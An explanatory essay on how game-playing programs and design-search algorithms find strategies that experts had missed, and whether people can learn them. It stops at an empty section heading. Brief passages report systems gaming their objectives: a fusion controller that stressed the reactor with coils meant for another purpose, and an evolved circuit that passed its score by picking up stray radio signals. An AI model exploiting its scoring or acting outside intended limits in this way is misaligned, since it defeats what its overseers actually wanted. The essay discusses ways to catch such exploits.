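# Explaining novel AI strategies and teaching them to human experts

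## What counts as a novel AI strategy, and what would it mean for an expert to learn it?

Computer programs that search many possibilities or learn by trial and error sometimes find moves, designs and mathematical constructions that specialists had not tried. A *novel AI strategy* is a move, plan or design that works, that an AI system found, and that was not part of expert practice at the time. Libratus, a poker program, beat champion players in 2017 with oversized bets that top players did not then use. Search algorithms have proposed quantum-optics experiments that people dismissed as impossible and later validated. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. Researchers want to know why these strategies work, and whether an expert who studies them gets better at solving new problems alone.

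One clear example comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside the program for ideas that chess players lack. In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks stand on the kingside (the right half of the board, from White's seat), facing a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture on that side. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which moves the queen back to White's first row, and then regroups the other pieces on the queenside, the opposite half of the board. This looks wrong to trained players because it takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to organise, but according to the researchers it is the only plan that keeps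 White's advantage.

The preprint of the same study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives more of the reasoning. White's pieces look active on the kingside but have no way to break through there. The queen is instead heading for c4, supported by a rook, a bishop and a pawn advance, and in AlphaZero's main line White comes out better after eight of its moves. A grandmaster who had a fixed amount of time for the position missed this idea and chose Rxh5, believing it was the only move that would equalise. The grandmaster and AlphaZero therefore differed on how good White's position was, as well as on the next move. The researchers speculate that people feel primed to keep playing where their pieces already stand, while AlphaZero changes plans more easily, but one position could hardly settle this.

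### Engines, networks and ratings

An *engine* is a program that plays or analyses a game. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the classic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In this design, a search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. Early engines took their chess knowledge from people. AlphaZero also looks ahead, but it evaluates positions with a neural network that learned the game without human examples.

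A *neural network* consists of layers of simple processing units. Each layer uses the numbers it receives to compute new numbers for the next layer. The numbers at any one layer are the network's *latent representation* of the input. One of AlphaZero's later layers represents a single chess position as 16,384 numbers. If the network has learned something about when to abandon an attack, that knowledge is somewhere in its numbers, but they are unlabeled, so nobody can identify it just by looking at them.

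The network acquires its knowledge through *reinforcement learning*, in which the program tries actions, receives a reward (+1 for a win, say) and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In *self-play* the program is its own opponent, so its opponent improves at the same pace. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues draw on, David Silver of DeepMind describes this process as stacking millions of "micro discoveries", with the program adopting whatever works at the moment and building on it. The program gets no reward for playing like a person or for having reasons that a person could follow.

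Chess measures strength with the *Elo rating*, a number that rises and falls with a player's results. Only the difference *d* between two players' ratings matters. The formula, as *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) states it, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. Schut and colleagues made use of two versions of AlphaZero that stood 75 points apart, and the formula gives the stronger version about 0.61, or 61 points from a hundred games. That is a real edge, though a modest one.

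Elo is a good measure of whether someone plays better after a course of study, but it doesn't show why. Two players with the same rating may know quite different things, and an engine being rated above a world champion does not by itself show that experts can learn anything from it.

### Where superhuman strength comes from

Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing human knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They focus on the last two and, for simplicity, call both "superhuman knowledge".

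No lesson can pass on computing power. In another position from the preprint by Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero plays Qa1 to activate the queen, although this gives Black chances to attack the white king. The move works because of a tactical resource a few moves later, a knight jump followed by a bishop move. The grandmaster who reviewed the line admired the resource but said that keeping the queens on the board would be a worry. A player who can't check every branch is probably right to avoid Qa1. Telling a human that Qa1 was best does little to help them in the next position, because establishing that the move was safe required that checking.

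New knowledge and new reasoning are different because a player can learn them and use them in later games without repeating the machine's search. Examples are a pattern to watch for, or a habit of asking a question that players usually skip. I don't think Qc1 is a good example of wholly new knowledge, because any grandmaster knows that pieces can switch wings.

The unfamiliar part is seeing that this position calls for it, even though everything on the board seems to favor the opposite. That is closer to reasoning in a new way with knowledge the expert already has.

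The sorting is not entirely clean, since AlphaZero found Qc1 by searching too. Schut and colleagues accept in the preprint that computational capacity "cannot be transferred", but people can still learn some of the ideas it produces. One workable test of whether a player has learned such an idea is whether a short cue narrows down where to look in a new position. If the player still has to repeat the whole search each time, the lesson has achieved nothing.

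### What people know and what machines know

Schut and colleagues draw human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. H includes the abilities that people's knowledge gives them. The overlap, M∩H, is the knowledge common to both, H−M is the knowledge found only in humans, and M−H is the knowledge found only in machines.

By their account, most research on the insides of neural networks stays within the overlap between human and machine knowledge. Typically, a researcher takes a concept that people already have a name for and looks for it in the network. This approach has found familiar chess ideas in AlphaZero, but it is poorly suited to finding unfamiliar ones.

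Human experts also know things that the machine doesn't (H−M). In one drawn endgame from the preprint, AlphaZero, playing Black, pushes a pawn to g4 and forces the draw. The grandmaster who reviewed this called it "definitely a wrong move" in practical terms, since Black could have played on without risk and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero was trained to play an equally strong opponent, with no reward for setting problems that a fallible one might get wrong. A machine's move can therefore surprise an expert without being useful to them, so a novel AI strategy has to work as well as look strange.

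The researchers focus on the region M−H. Their best-known example of it is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The weakness of this picture is that the border of H is hard to draw. Nobody has a list of everything that chess players know, and the border moves when players take up a machine's idea, because the idea then belongs to both circles. Schut and colleagues also grant that calling a chess idea new is somewhat subjective. Almost any plan resembles one that already has a name, such as giving up material for long-term compensation, and the novelty may lie only in the kind of position where the plan applies. Experts may not see much novelty at all. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to sacrifice a bishop, while AlphaZero preferred a quiet pawn move. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster judged it "technically strong but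 again within [the] human perspective".

To get around this, the researchers measured whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games. The result is definite, but it doesn't quite establish whether the concept is new to people, because they know more than they have played.

In the study, a *concept* is a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, leaves out irrelevant details, and can be passed from one agent to another. Someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. Some of the knowledge that machines have and humans lack (M−H) may be impossible for any human to learn, which is one reason the study recruited chess champions. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that learners can, with help, learn things just beyond what they can manage alone, and the best chess players are the most likely to be that close to AlphaZero's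 ideas.

### Michie's three criteria

The computer scientist Donald Michie was asking for machines that teach long before AlphaZero. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, already treated intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, beyond making a program's information more accurate, larger in amount or cheaper to deliver. In 1988 he proposed three criteria, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise:

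- *Weak*: the system predicts better as it gets more data.
- *Strong*: it also states its hypotheses in symbolic form, for example as logical rules.
- *Ultra-strong*: it also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than a person who has studied the training data alone.

Muggleton and colleagues point out that most modern machine learning fits the weak criterion. AlphaZero on its own meets only this criterion, because it gets stronger with more games but outputs just a move and some numbers.

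The ultra-strong criterion requires people taught what the machine learned to outperform people who study only its training data. Beating their own earlier scores isn't enough, because people also learn from raw examples. AlphaZero's training data are its own games, so a strict test in chess would compare players who study an extracted concept with players who spend the same time on ordinary AlphaZero games. The criterion's demand for symbolic form also fits chess awkwardly. Schut and colleagues share Michie's aim, but their study doesn't match his wording. They teach by showing players positions together with AlphaZero's continuations, and give them no written rule.

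King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, takes from Michie the practical lesson that someone has to check whether people can use a hypothesis correctly before calling it comprehensible, even if its developers describe it as interpretable. Explanations can fail. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that some machine-learned theories left people worse at simple games than learning unaided did, and *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concluded that explanations from large language models are not yet good enough to teach people a learning strategy.

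### Copying a solution and applying its idea

Suppose a grandmaster sees the move Qc1 on an engine's screen. At minimum, they can copy it. Anyone with the engine can do the same, even someone who barely knows the rules, and the gain lasts only as long as they have the engine.

They can also memorise it and play Qc1 unaided if the same position comes up again. This helps in the opening, where positions recur. By move 37, a game has usually diverged from earlier games, so the memory will probably never be useful.

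Or they can explain that White cannot get through on the kingside, so the queen should come round to c4. That is true and helpful, but a commentator can repeat it without being able to tell which other positions it fits. A player might also be able to use an idea that nobody can state well. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to label their concepts without oversimplifying, and no player could find a move from their rough description of the concept behind Qc1 as dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board.

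Finally, they can apply the idea without an engine. In a position with different pieces on different squares, they notice that the attack has stalled and find the regrouping. Here, *transfer* means only that a person who has studied a machine's solutions does better on new problems without the machine's help.

Muggleton and colleagues measured the distinction with a test modelled on school reading tests, in which pupils study a text and then answer questions about it. Their participants studied a short logic program. In one example, the relation p1 holds between a parent and their child, and p holds between two people connected by two steps of p1. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p holds between John and Harry, because p means "grandparent of", although the word "grandparent" does not appear in the program.

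They then define a program's comprehensibility, for a given group of people, as the group's mean accuracy in classifying new material after studying the program briefly and without seeing it again. Participants therefore cannot succeed by copying or memorising, and they do not have to explain what they learned. The AlphaZero study used a similar design. Four grandmasters solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then did better on puzzles they had not seen. The sample was so small that the researchers call the result a proof of concept.

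How new a problem has to be is a matter of degree. King, writing about how to evaluate AI systems that do science, distinguishes superficial reuse from conceptual transfer. Running the same optimiser on another set of parameters is weak evidence of generality, while recognising that a new problem needs a different representation or causal model is much stronger evidence. Similarly, a player who finds the right regrouping in a fresh puzzle on the same concept has shown transfer, but finding it in a tournament game shows more, because someone solving a puzzle already knows there is something to find.

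## How does a game-playing program find moves that experts would not consider?

AlphaZero found Qc1 with a method that DeepMind first built for Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. No program can check every continuation, so it needs a way to choose which moves to examine and to judge a position without playing it to the end.

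DeepMind's programs use neural networks to produce a *policy* and a *value*. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which measures how promising the move looks before any look-ahead. The value is a single number that measures how good the position is for the player whose turn it is.

The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in 2016 used separate networks for policy (which moves to consider) and value (who is likely to win). Its developers first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It started from random play, given only the rules, and used a single network for both policy and value. AlphaZero later applied the same approach to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

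A game-playing program finds moves that experts would not consider by searching, whether its policy imitates experts or starts out random. A policy that imitates experts will seldom recommend a move they avoid, and a random policy does not favor good moves over bad ones.

### The search

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of future positions, one *simulation* at a time. A simulation runs as follows:

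1. Start from the current position and follow moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score, until reaching a position that the tree does not yet contain.
2. Add that position and run the network on it once. The tree stores the value and the probabilities of the next moves.
3. Go back up the path, add one visit to every move on it, and update each move's average value.

The score settles where the search looks. Silver and colleagues give each move two terms, Q and U, and follow the move with the largest sum. Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move. The other term is

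U = k · P / (1 + N).

P is the *prior*, the probability that the policy gave the move, and N is the number of visits so far. The factor k is the same for every move in the position. A common choice is a constant *c* times the square root of T, the total visits to all the moves there, so that

score = Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N).

The second term is a bonus that is largest for moves with a high prior from the policy and few visits so far. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus. If the search keeps visiting other moves, T rises while N stays the same, and the bonus grows. The search will therefore visit any move with a prior above zero if it runs long enough.

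In an invented example, a program chooses between two moves, A and B. A is the natural move, with a prior of 0.95, and every simulation of it returns a value of 0.10, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). B looks odd and has a prior of 0.05, but the positions it leads to are worth 0.40. Let c = 1, and let Q = 0 for any unvisited move. The first simulation goes to A.

| Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next simulation |
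|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.050 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 0.373 | 0.158 | A |
| 30 | 0 | 0.268 | 0.274 | B |
| 30 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.539 | B |
| 30 | 71 | 0.408 | 0.407 | A |

The search does not try B in its first thirty simulations, so a program that stopped there would play A. Then B's growing bonus overtakes A's score, the network evaluates the position after B, and the good value keeps the search on B for 71 visits in a row. After 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move in its first training run, B has about 1,475 visits and A about 125.

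The method can still miss a surprising move. If the network wrongly rates the first position after B at −0.2, the search returns to A and does not try B again until more than 210 simulations have run. To find a surprising move, the search needs enough simulations to visit it once, and then either an accurate value estimate or enough further visits to correct a bad one.

### Training on the search's own choices

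When the search ends, AlphaGo Zero picks each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the number of times the search visited the move and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, each move's probability equals its share of the visits. As τ approaches zero, the program almost always plays the most visited move. In the example, with τ = 1, the search turns priors of 0.95 and 0.05 into probabilities of roughly 0.08 and 0.92.

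Silver and colleagues then use those search probabilities, written π, as the lesson for the network. The program plays a whole game against itself and stores each position with its π and with the final result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the difference between the value *v* and the game's actual result. The second penalises differences between the move probabilities *p* and those produced by the search. The third keeps the parameters small so that the network doesn't just memorise its games. The constant *c* here is different from the one in the search.

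For the invented position, training raises B's prior from 0.05 towards 0.92. The next time a similar position comes up, the search tries B almost at once and can use its simulations to explore what happens after B. What it finds there becomes the next training target. Each search improves on the policy, training builds that improvement into the policy, and the next search starts from the better policy. This is the mechanism behind the "micro discoveries" that David Silver describes.

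AlphaGo Zero repeated this loop for three days, playing 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

No term in the loss compares the program's moves with human moves. Silver and colleagues tested how much that matters by training a second network, with the same architecture, to predict the moves in human games. This network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero still defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers think AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The comparison is only weak evidence of this, because any player who makes fewer mistakes than people will also be harder to predict from human games.

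Some strange moves have a more mundane source: the reward, which counts wins and ignores the margin. AlphaGo would therefore choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. In its second game against Lee, commentators thought move 167 was a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. One professional, An Younggil, suggested reading such slack-looking moves as a declaration of victory. A student who copied them without AlphaGo's lead or accuracy would just lose points.

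### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game against Lee, in Seoul on 10 March 2016. On move 36, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo played move 37 diagonally next to it, one line further from the edge. Go players call this a *shoulder hit*, a move that presses a stone down towards the edge of the board.

The move looked wrong because it was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, and players learn early to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth. A shoulder hit on the fifth line pushes the opponent along the fourth, where every stone secures a good deal of territory, and gives the attacker only loose influence over the centre in return. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues draw on, Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that some players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had misplaced the stone. Michael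 Redmond, the professional commentating in English, called the move creative and unique. Lee took an unusually long time to answer and resigned after 211 moves.

The people who built AlphaGo had no more insight into why it chose the move than the audience did. Marc Lanctot, who had helped to build it, watched from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the game to the room. In the account Lanctot wrote for Dharna and colleagues, Baker was taken aback, paused, and then spent some time trying to work out why the program had chosen the move, which he wouldn't have expected in a human game. The room spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan could be. Lanctot says he realized how unexpected the move was only when he saw the public reaction, which included articles about that one stone and printed T-shirts.

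Accounts of AlphaGo's move usually include a figure for its probability. CHIP's Polish article *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026) puts it at 1 in 10,000 without giving a source. The figure is usually described as AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human would play there. That would fit a policy that began by imitating experts, but the number deserves some caution.

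If it is right, the policy nearly ruled the move out, but the search selected it anyway. In the invented example, if B had a prior of 0.0001, the search would first visit it after about a million simulations. AlphaGo's actual search differed in its details, so this is not an estimate for the game in Seoul, but it shows how many simulations a program may have to run before it tries such a move.

Observers also disagree about how much the stone contributed to the win. Silver says it made a pattern in the centre that eventually won the game. Lee said afterwards that he never felt he was leading, but An Younggil praised Lee's reply as "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. We can safely say that a very strong program judged the move best, that professionals had not expected it, and that the program won the game.

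### The corner patterns of AlphaGo Zero

One move in one game is weak evidence that a program has discovered something new. AlphaGo Zero's self-play games provide better evidence, because Silver and colleagues could go through them and identify when the program learned what it did.

The researchers looked at *joseki*, the set sequences that players use in the corners and have refined over centuries. They show when five human joseki first appeared in training, and which corner sequence the program played most often at different stages. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which begins with a stone deep in the opponent's corner and is common among professionals. Later it favoured a variation that professionals had not known.

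Silver remembers the same pattern in the longer, 40-day training run. He says the program discovered all the joseki that people play, then discarded some in favour of its own, which top players now study. His claim about "all" joseki goes further than the five published examples. The program abandoned the human sequences only after it had played them and become stronger, so its different choices weren't due to unfamiliarity with them, as a beginner's might be.

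The rest of the program's learning only partly resembled a human's. After 3 hours it captured stones greedily, much as beginners do. At 19 hours it could handle the basics of keeping groups alive and weighing influence against territory, and at 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once. But it understood *ladders*, which are zigzag chases across the board, only much later, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. A person can follow a ladder easily by seeing the repeating pattern, but a ladder can run for dozens of moves, so a search that has to follow each step plausibly needs a lot of computation. The order in which a machine learns things may therefore be a poor guide to the order in which to teach them.

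### When the right move is a mixture

In chess and Go, both players see everything, and a position has a best move (or several equally good ones). In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and if a player always responds to a situation the same way, an opponent can work out the pattern and exploit it.

The standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing at random, with each option equally likely. In poker, it means bluffing with some hands at a certain rate. A developer of a Stratego program, quoted in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), says that rate is hard to work out because opponents come to expect bluffs from someone who bluffs often, which makes each bluff worth less.

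The overbets of Libratus make sense in these terms. Take a simplified last round of betting. The pot holds P, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or nothing bets B. An opponent who calls wins P + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise. If a fraction x of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

x(P + B) − (1 − x)B,

which is zero when x = B / (P + 2B). At that rate the opponent gains nothing by calling more often or by folding more often. For a bet the size of the pot, x is one third. For a bet of 10,000 into a pot of 100, it is just under one half. So a huge bet lets the bettor get away with more bluffs, as long as they keep the proportion right. Someone who makes it only with strong hands will see everyone fold, and someone who makes it mostly with weak ones will get called.

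Noam Brown, who led the work on Libratus, gives similar figures in the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. With 100 dollars in the pot, people would bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or 150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Players with the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes trying to decide whether Libratus had the best hand or was bluffing. They lost even though the team gave them a log of all the program's hands every evening, whereas a player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands.

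Top players already knew about huge bets but ignored them, Brown says, because they associated them with bad players who went all-in for no reason. Libratus was new in the proportions it used and the occasions it chose, and neither is visible in a single hand. A chess player can learn something from Qc1 by studying one position closely, but a poker player needs many hands, or the principle behind the ratio, to learn when to overbet.

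### Ataraxos

Stratego hides far more information than Texas hold'em. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board, and the opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. When two pieces meet, both players reveal them and the weaker one is usually removed. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag.

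Stratego has too many possible game states for the usual search methods. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents DeepMind's program DeepNash, which learned an approximate Nash equilibrium through self-play, without search. It reached expert level, though it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it at the 2023 world championship.

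Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, reintroduced search with a program called Ataraxos. One network arranges the pieces, a second chooses moves, and a third, the belief network, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Self-play is unstable in games like this because each side keeps adapting to the other's latest strategy, and the two can end up cycling through the same strategies. The researchers reduce this instability with a penalty that pulls the program towards random play. They start training with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduce both together. When they relaxed the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then its play lost variety and often became easy to exploit.

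Before a move, the belief network samples possible identities for the hidden pieces. Ataraxos uses these samples to simulate play after each candidate move, averages the values of the positions it reaches, and updates its move probabilities with one more step like those used in training. It then picks a move at random according to the updated probabilities. In the main match it used 1,000 simulated continuations of 40 moves each (counting both sides), which took about 1.26 seconds.

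The whole training run took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a veteran of the game calls the best player ever, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) dates the match to July 2025, and *Nature* published the result on 30 September 2026. Niemeijer had three weeks, earned extra money for each win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. The researchers report in the Ataraxos game archive that Vincent de Boer, another former champion, considered this fixed strategy a large handicap for the machine. At the world championship in August 2025, the program won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost the other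 two.

Sokota and colleagues also collected players' observations about Ataraxos's style. It puts strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and more often hides its flag in the back corners, which people consider hard to defend. Its arrangements have less predictable structure. It uses some common bluffs sparingly and makes others that people consider too risky to try. Players call some of its gambles arrogant because the moves seem to disrespect the opponent, yet it will accept a draw in the opening if pressing on would lose on average. When behind, it stalls and pesters in ways that some players find rude.

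Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers behind Ataraxos, says in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that the program handles risk differently from people. A person may get scared when their most valuable piece is exposed and reveal its identity by overreacting, but Ataraxos does not overcorrect. Players also said that it seemed unnaturally lucky, always having the right piece in the right place. These are impressions from people who mostly lost, and nobody has compared how often Ataraxos and professionals bluff and gamble. Ataraxos probably seemed lucky to its opponents because it estimates probabilities well.

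A similar unease appears in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in which players reveal their orders simultaneously. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who worked on Meta's Diplomacy programs, told Dharna and colleagues that one of them, Diplodocus, played Germany, traditionally an army power, with fleets and left its western border open to France. Most French players didn't attack, because a naval Germany didn't look like a threat. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players, himself included, would get better average results with this opening. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the thought of ruining a game that would otherwise have gone well. The program maximises its average result, while he also cares about the bad cases.

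### Creativity or deeper search?

Silver calls Move 37 a clear example of computer creativity. Dharna and colleagues broadly agree, taking such cases as evidence that programs trained on reward can invent new knowledge and don't merely recombine what they have seen. The skeptical view is that these programs examine more continuations than people can, and that a surprising move is just the result of a long calculation.

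AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without look-ahead, which supports the sceptic's view. After 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Silver and colleagues rated its raw network, which plays the policy's top move with no search, at 3,055. Under the Elo formula, taken literally, the raw network would score about five points in a million games against the full program. Move 37 also fits the sceptic's view if the policy really gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000.

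But 3,055 is a remarkable rating for a player that never looks ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 used search and was rated 3,144. In Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with 8 pieces a side, the Ataraxos policy without search narrowly beat Niemeijer, then ranked first in the world, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional engine that it defeated, searched 70 million. AlphaZero uses far more computation to evaluate each position, so these figures do not show that it used less computation overall. They do show that it won by judging positions better and choosing more carefully which ones to examine, rather than through raw speed.

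Another example, M-FOS, uses no tree search. Dharna and colleagues describe it as a method for training small agents that repeatedly play the same simple game against each other. The agents discovered *extortion*, a strategy that secures a larger share of the gains than the opponent gets. Human theorists had identified it only within the previous fifteen years, and M-FOS was given no information about it.

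Gaps in the programs' play give sceptics a better argument. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) reports that people have found Go positions that would lose against a relative newcomer but easily beat a program of this kind. A person who understood the game deeply would be unlikely to fall for something a newcomer can handle. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study that found learning patterns was not enough for Nim, a children's matchstick game with a known optimal strategy. Perfect play in Nim follows from a short arithmetical rule about all the piles together, and positions that look almost alike can need opposite treatment. A program may therefore play brilliantly over a wide range of positions without having the general idea that a person would read into its moves.

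Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "search" for both the look-ahead before a particular move and the trial and error over millions of games, whose results are stored in the network. Calling that trial and error "only search" does little to diminish it, since human players also developed their joseki (standard corner sequences in Go) by trying things and keeping what worked.

People who hope to learn from the program need to know whether a given move came from the search or the network, because a lesson cannot pass on look-ahead alone. If training has moved the idea into the network, the policy will favour similar moves in new positions even with the search switched off, which means there is something general to learn. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences very likely pass this test, because the network was trained on the choices that made them the sequences the program preferred.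 Move 37 did not pass it at the time, according to the usual account of the move's probability.

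## Can designers and scientists say why machine-found designs work?

A good idea found by a Go program may exist only as numbers in its network. Engineers and scientists who use related methods get something they can examine part by part, such as an antenna, a laboratory set-up or a formula. They have understood some of these designs thoroughly and others hardly at all. How well they understand a design depends a lot on the form in which the machine produces it.

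### Inverse design and evolutionary search

An engineer usually picks a structure, works out how it will behave and then adjusts it. *Inverse design* starts from the other end. The engineer states the wanted behaviour, and an algorithm searches for a structure that produces it. The search has five ingredients:

- an *objective*: what the structure should do, and what limits it must respect;
- a *candidate*: one possible structure, in the form of numbers or instructions that a computer can change;
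- a *simulator*: a program that predicts how the candidate would behave;
- a *score*: a single number for how well that behaviour meets the objective;
- *variation*: a rule for making new candidates out of old ones.

The program simulates a candidate, scores it, varies it and repeats. *Evolutionary search* keeps a whole population of candidates, copies the best scorers with random changes and discards the rest. Other programs calculate which small change to each number would raise the score fastest, then make those changes. An inverse-design program needs to succeed only once, so its users can let it run for weeks, whereas a game program has to find a new move every turn.

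Machine-found designs often look wrong to engineers because they lack symmetry and separate parts. Engineers like to give each part one job, so that they can analyse it alone and replace it if it fails. But when designs are scored only on performance, one bent piece of metal that does three jobs scores as well as three separate pieces that do the same jobs equally well.

Regular designs are also rare. A hypothetical flat structure made of a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or bare, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible layouts, about 10¹²⁰. Only 2²⁰⁰ of them, about 10⁶⁰, have a left half that mirrors the right. A search will practically never land on a symmetric layout unless symmetry raises the score or the engineers build it into the candidates.

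Engineers also leave limits out of objectives when they seem too obvious to write down. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that learned by trial and error to hold hot plasma in place inside an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy and asked the team not to use it again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it then kept the plasma stable without the strain.

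### Designs that work and stay opaque

In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with an antenna found by evolutionary search. It looks like a bent paper clip. The program varied instructions for bending a wire, and a simulator predicted the radio signal each shape would send. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the engineers changed the objective and ran the search again. Dharna and colleagues cite evolved antennas as a reminder that automated discovery is decades old.

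Physicists know the laws that govern such an antenna, and anyone with the right software can calculate how this one radiates. But the calculation treats the wire as a whole and doesn't show what any one bend does, so an engineer can copy the antenna and still learn little about designing the next one.

A circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996 is harder to explain. Thompson used a chip whose connections software can rewire. The computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip, rather than a simulator, and scored what it did. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, the steady pulse that normally synchronizes a digital circuit. The search found a circuit that did this with fewer than half of the 100 cells available.

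Thompson held cells at constant values and watched for a change to find out which ones mattered. A few mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They presumably acted through stray electrical effects inside the chip. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to another area of the same chip. A wiring diagram can't explain such a circuit because it leaves out the physics that the circuit relies on.

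Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University designs wireless chips, on which patterns of metal steer high-frequency signals. Simulating a pattern is slow, so the group trained a neural network to predict how patterns will behave, which lets a search program try a great many of them. The resulting layouts look random. When Princeton announced the work in January 2025, Sengupta said that people cannot really understand these designs, although the designs can work better than conventional ones. He added that human designers still have to correct the program's mistakes. The underlying physics is known, but hundreds of small patches of metal affect one another, and nobody has found a simpler way to describe their combined effect.

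### Discoveries and exploits

A design that nobody can explain may work for the wrong reason. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 case in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. They withheld capacitors, the components that normally help set the rhythm. The score rewarded a circuit for producing any signal, for coming close to 25,000 cycles a second, and for holding that frequency.

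One evolved circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was unstable. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using the tracks on its own board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. It scored well because those waves stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds sampled for the score.

Engineers usually guard against exploits by building the design, but this design was a physical circuit from the start. Bird and Layzell found the exploit by examining the output with an instrument that wasn't used for scoring. Moving the board to a room without computers would presumably have exposed it too.

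Researchers can easily check a design found in simulation by running it through a second simulator that other people wrote with different approximations. A design that exploits a bug or a rounding error in one program will probably fail in the other, but this check won't catch a design that exploits an assumption both programs share. Building the design physically tests what the simulators leave out. It should preferably be built and tested in more than one place, since Thompson's circuit was sensitive even to its position on the chip.

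Removing parts tests the explanation of a design as well as the design itself. If someone claims that a particular component is essential, the device should fail without it and still work without the components that the explanation ignores. A simplified version that still works is therefore good evidence that people have found the parts that matter. An explanation of Thompson's circuit based only on its wiring would have failed this test, because anyone who rebuilt the circuit from it would have left out the unconnected cells, and the new circuit would have worked badly.

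### From an impossible result to a principle

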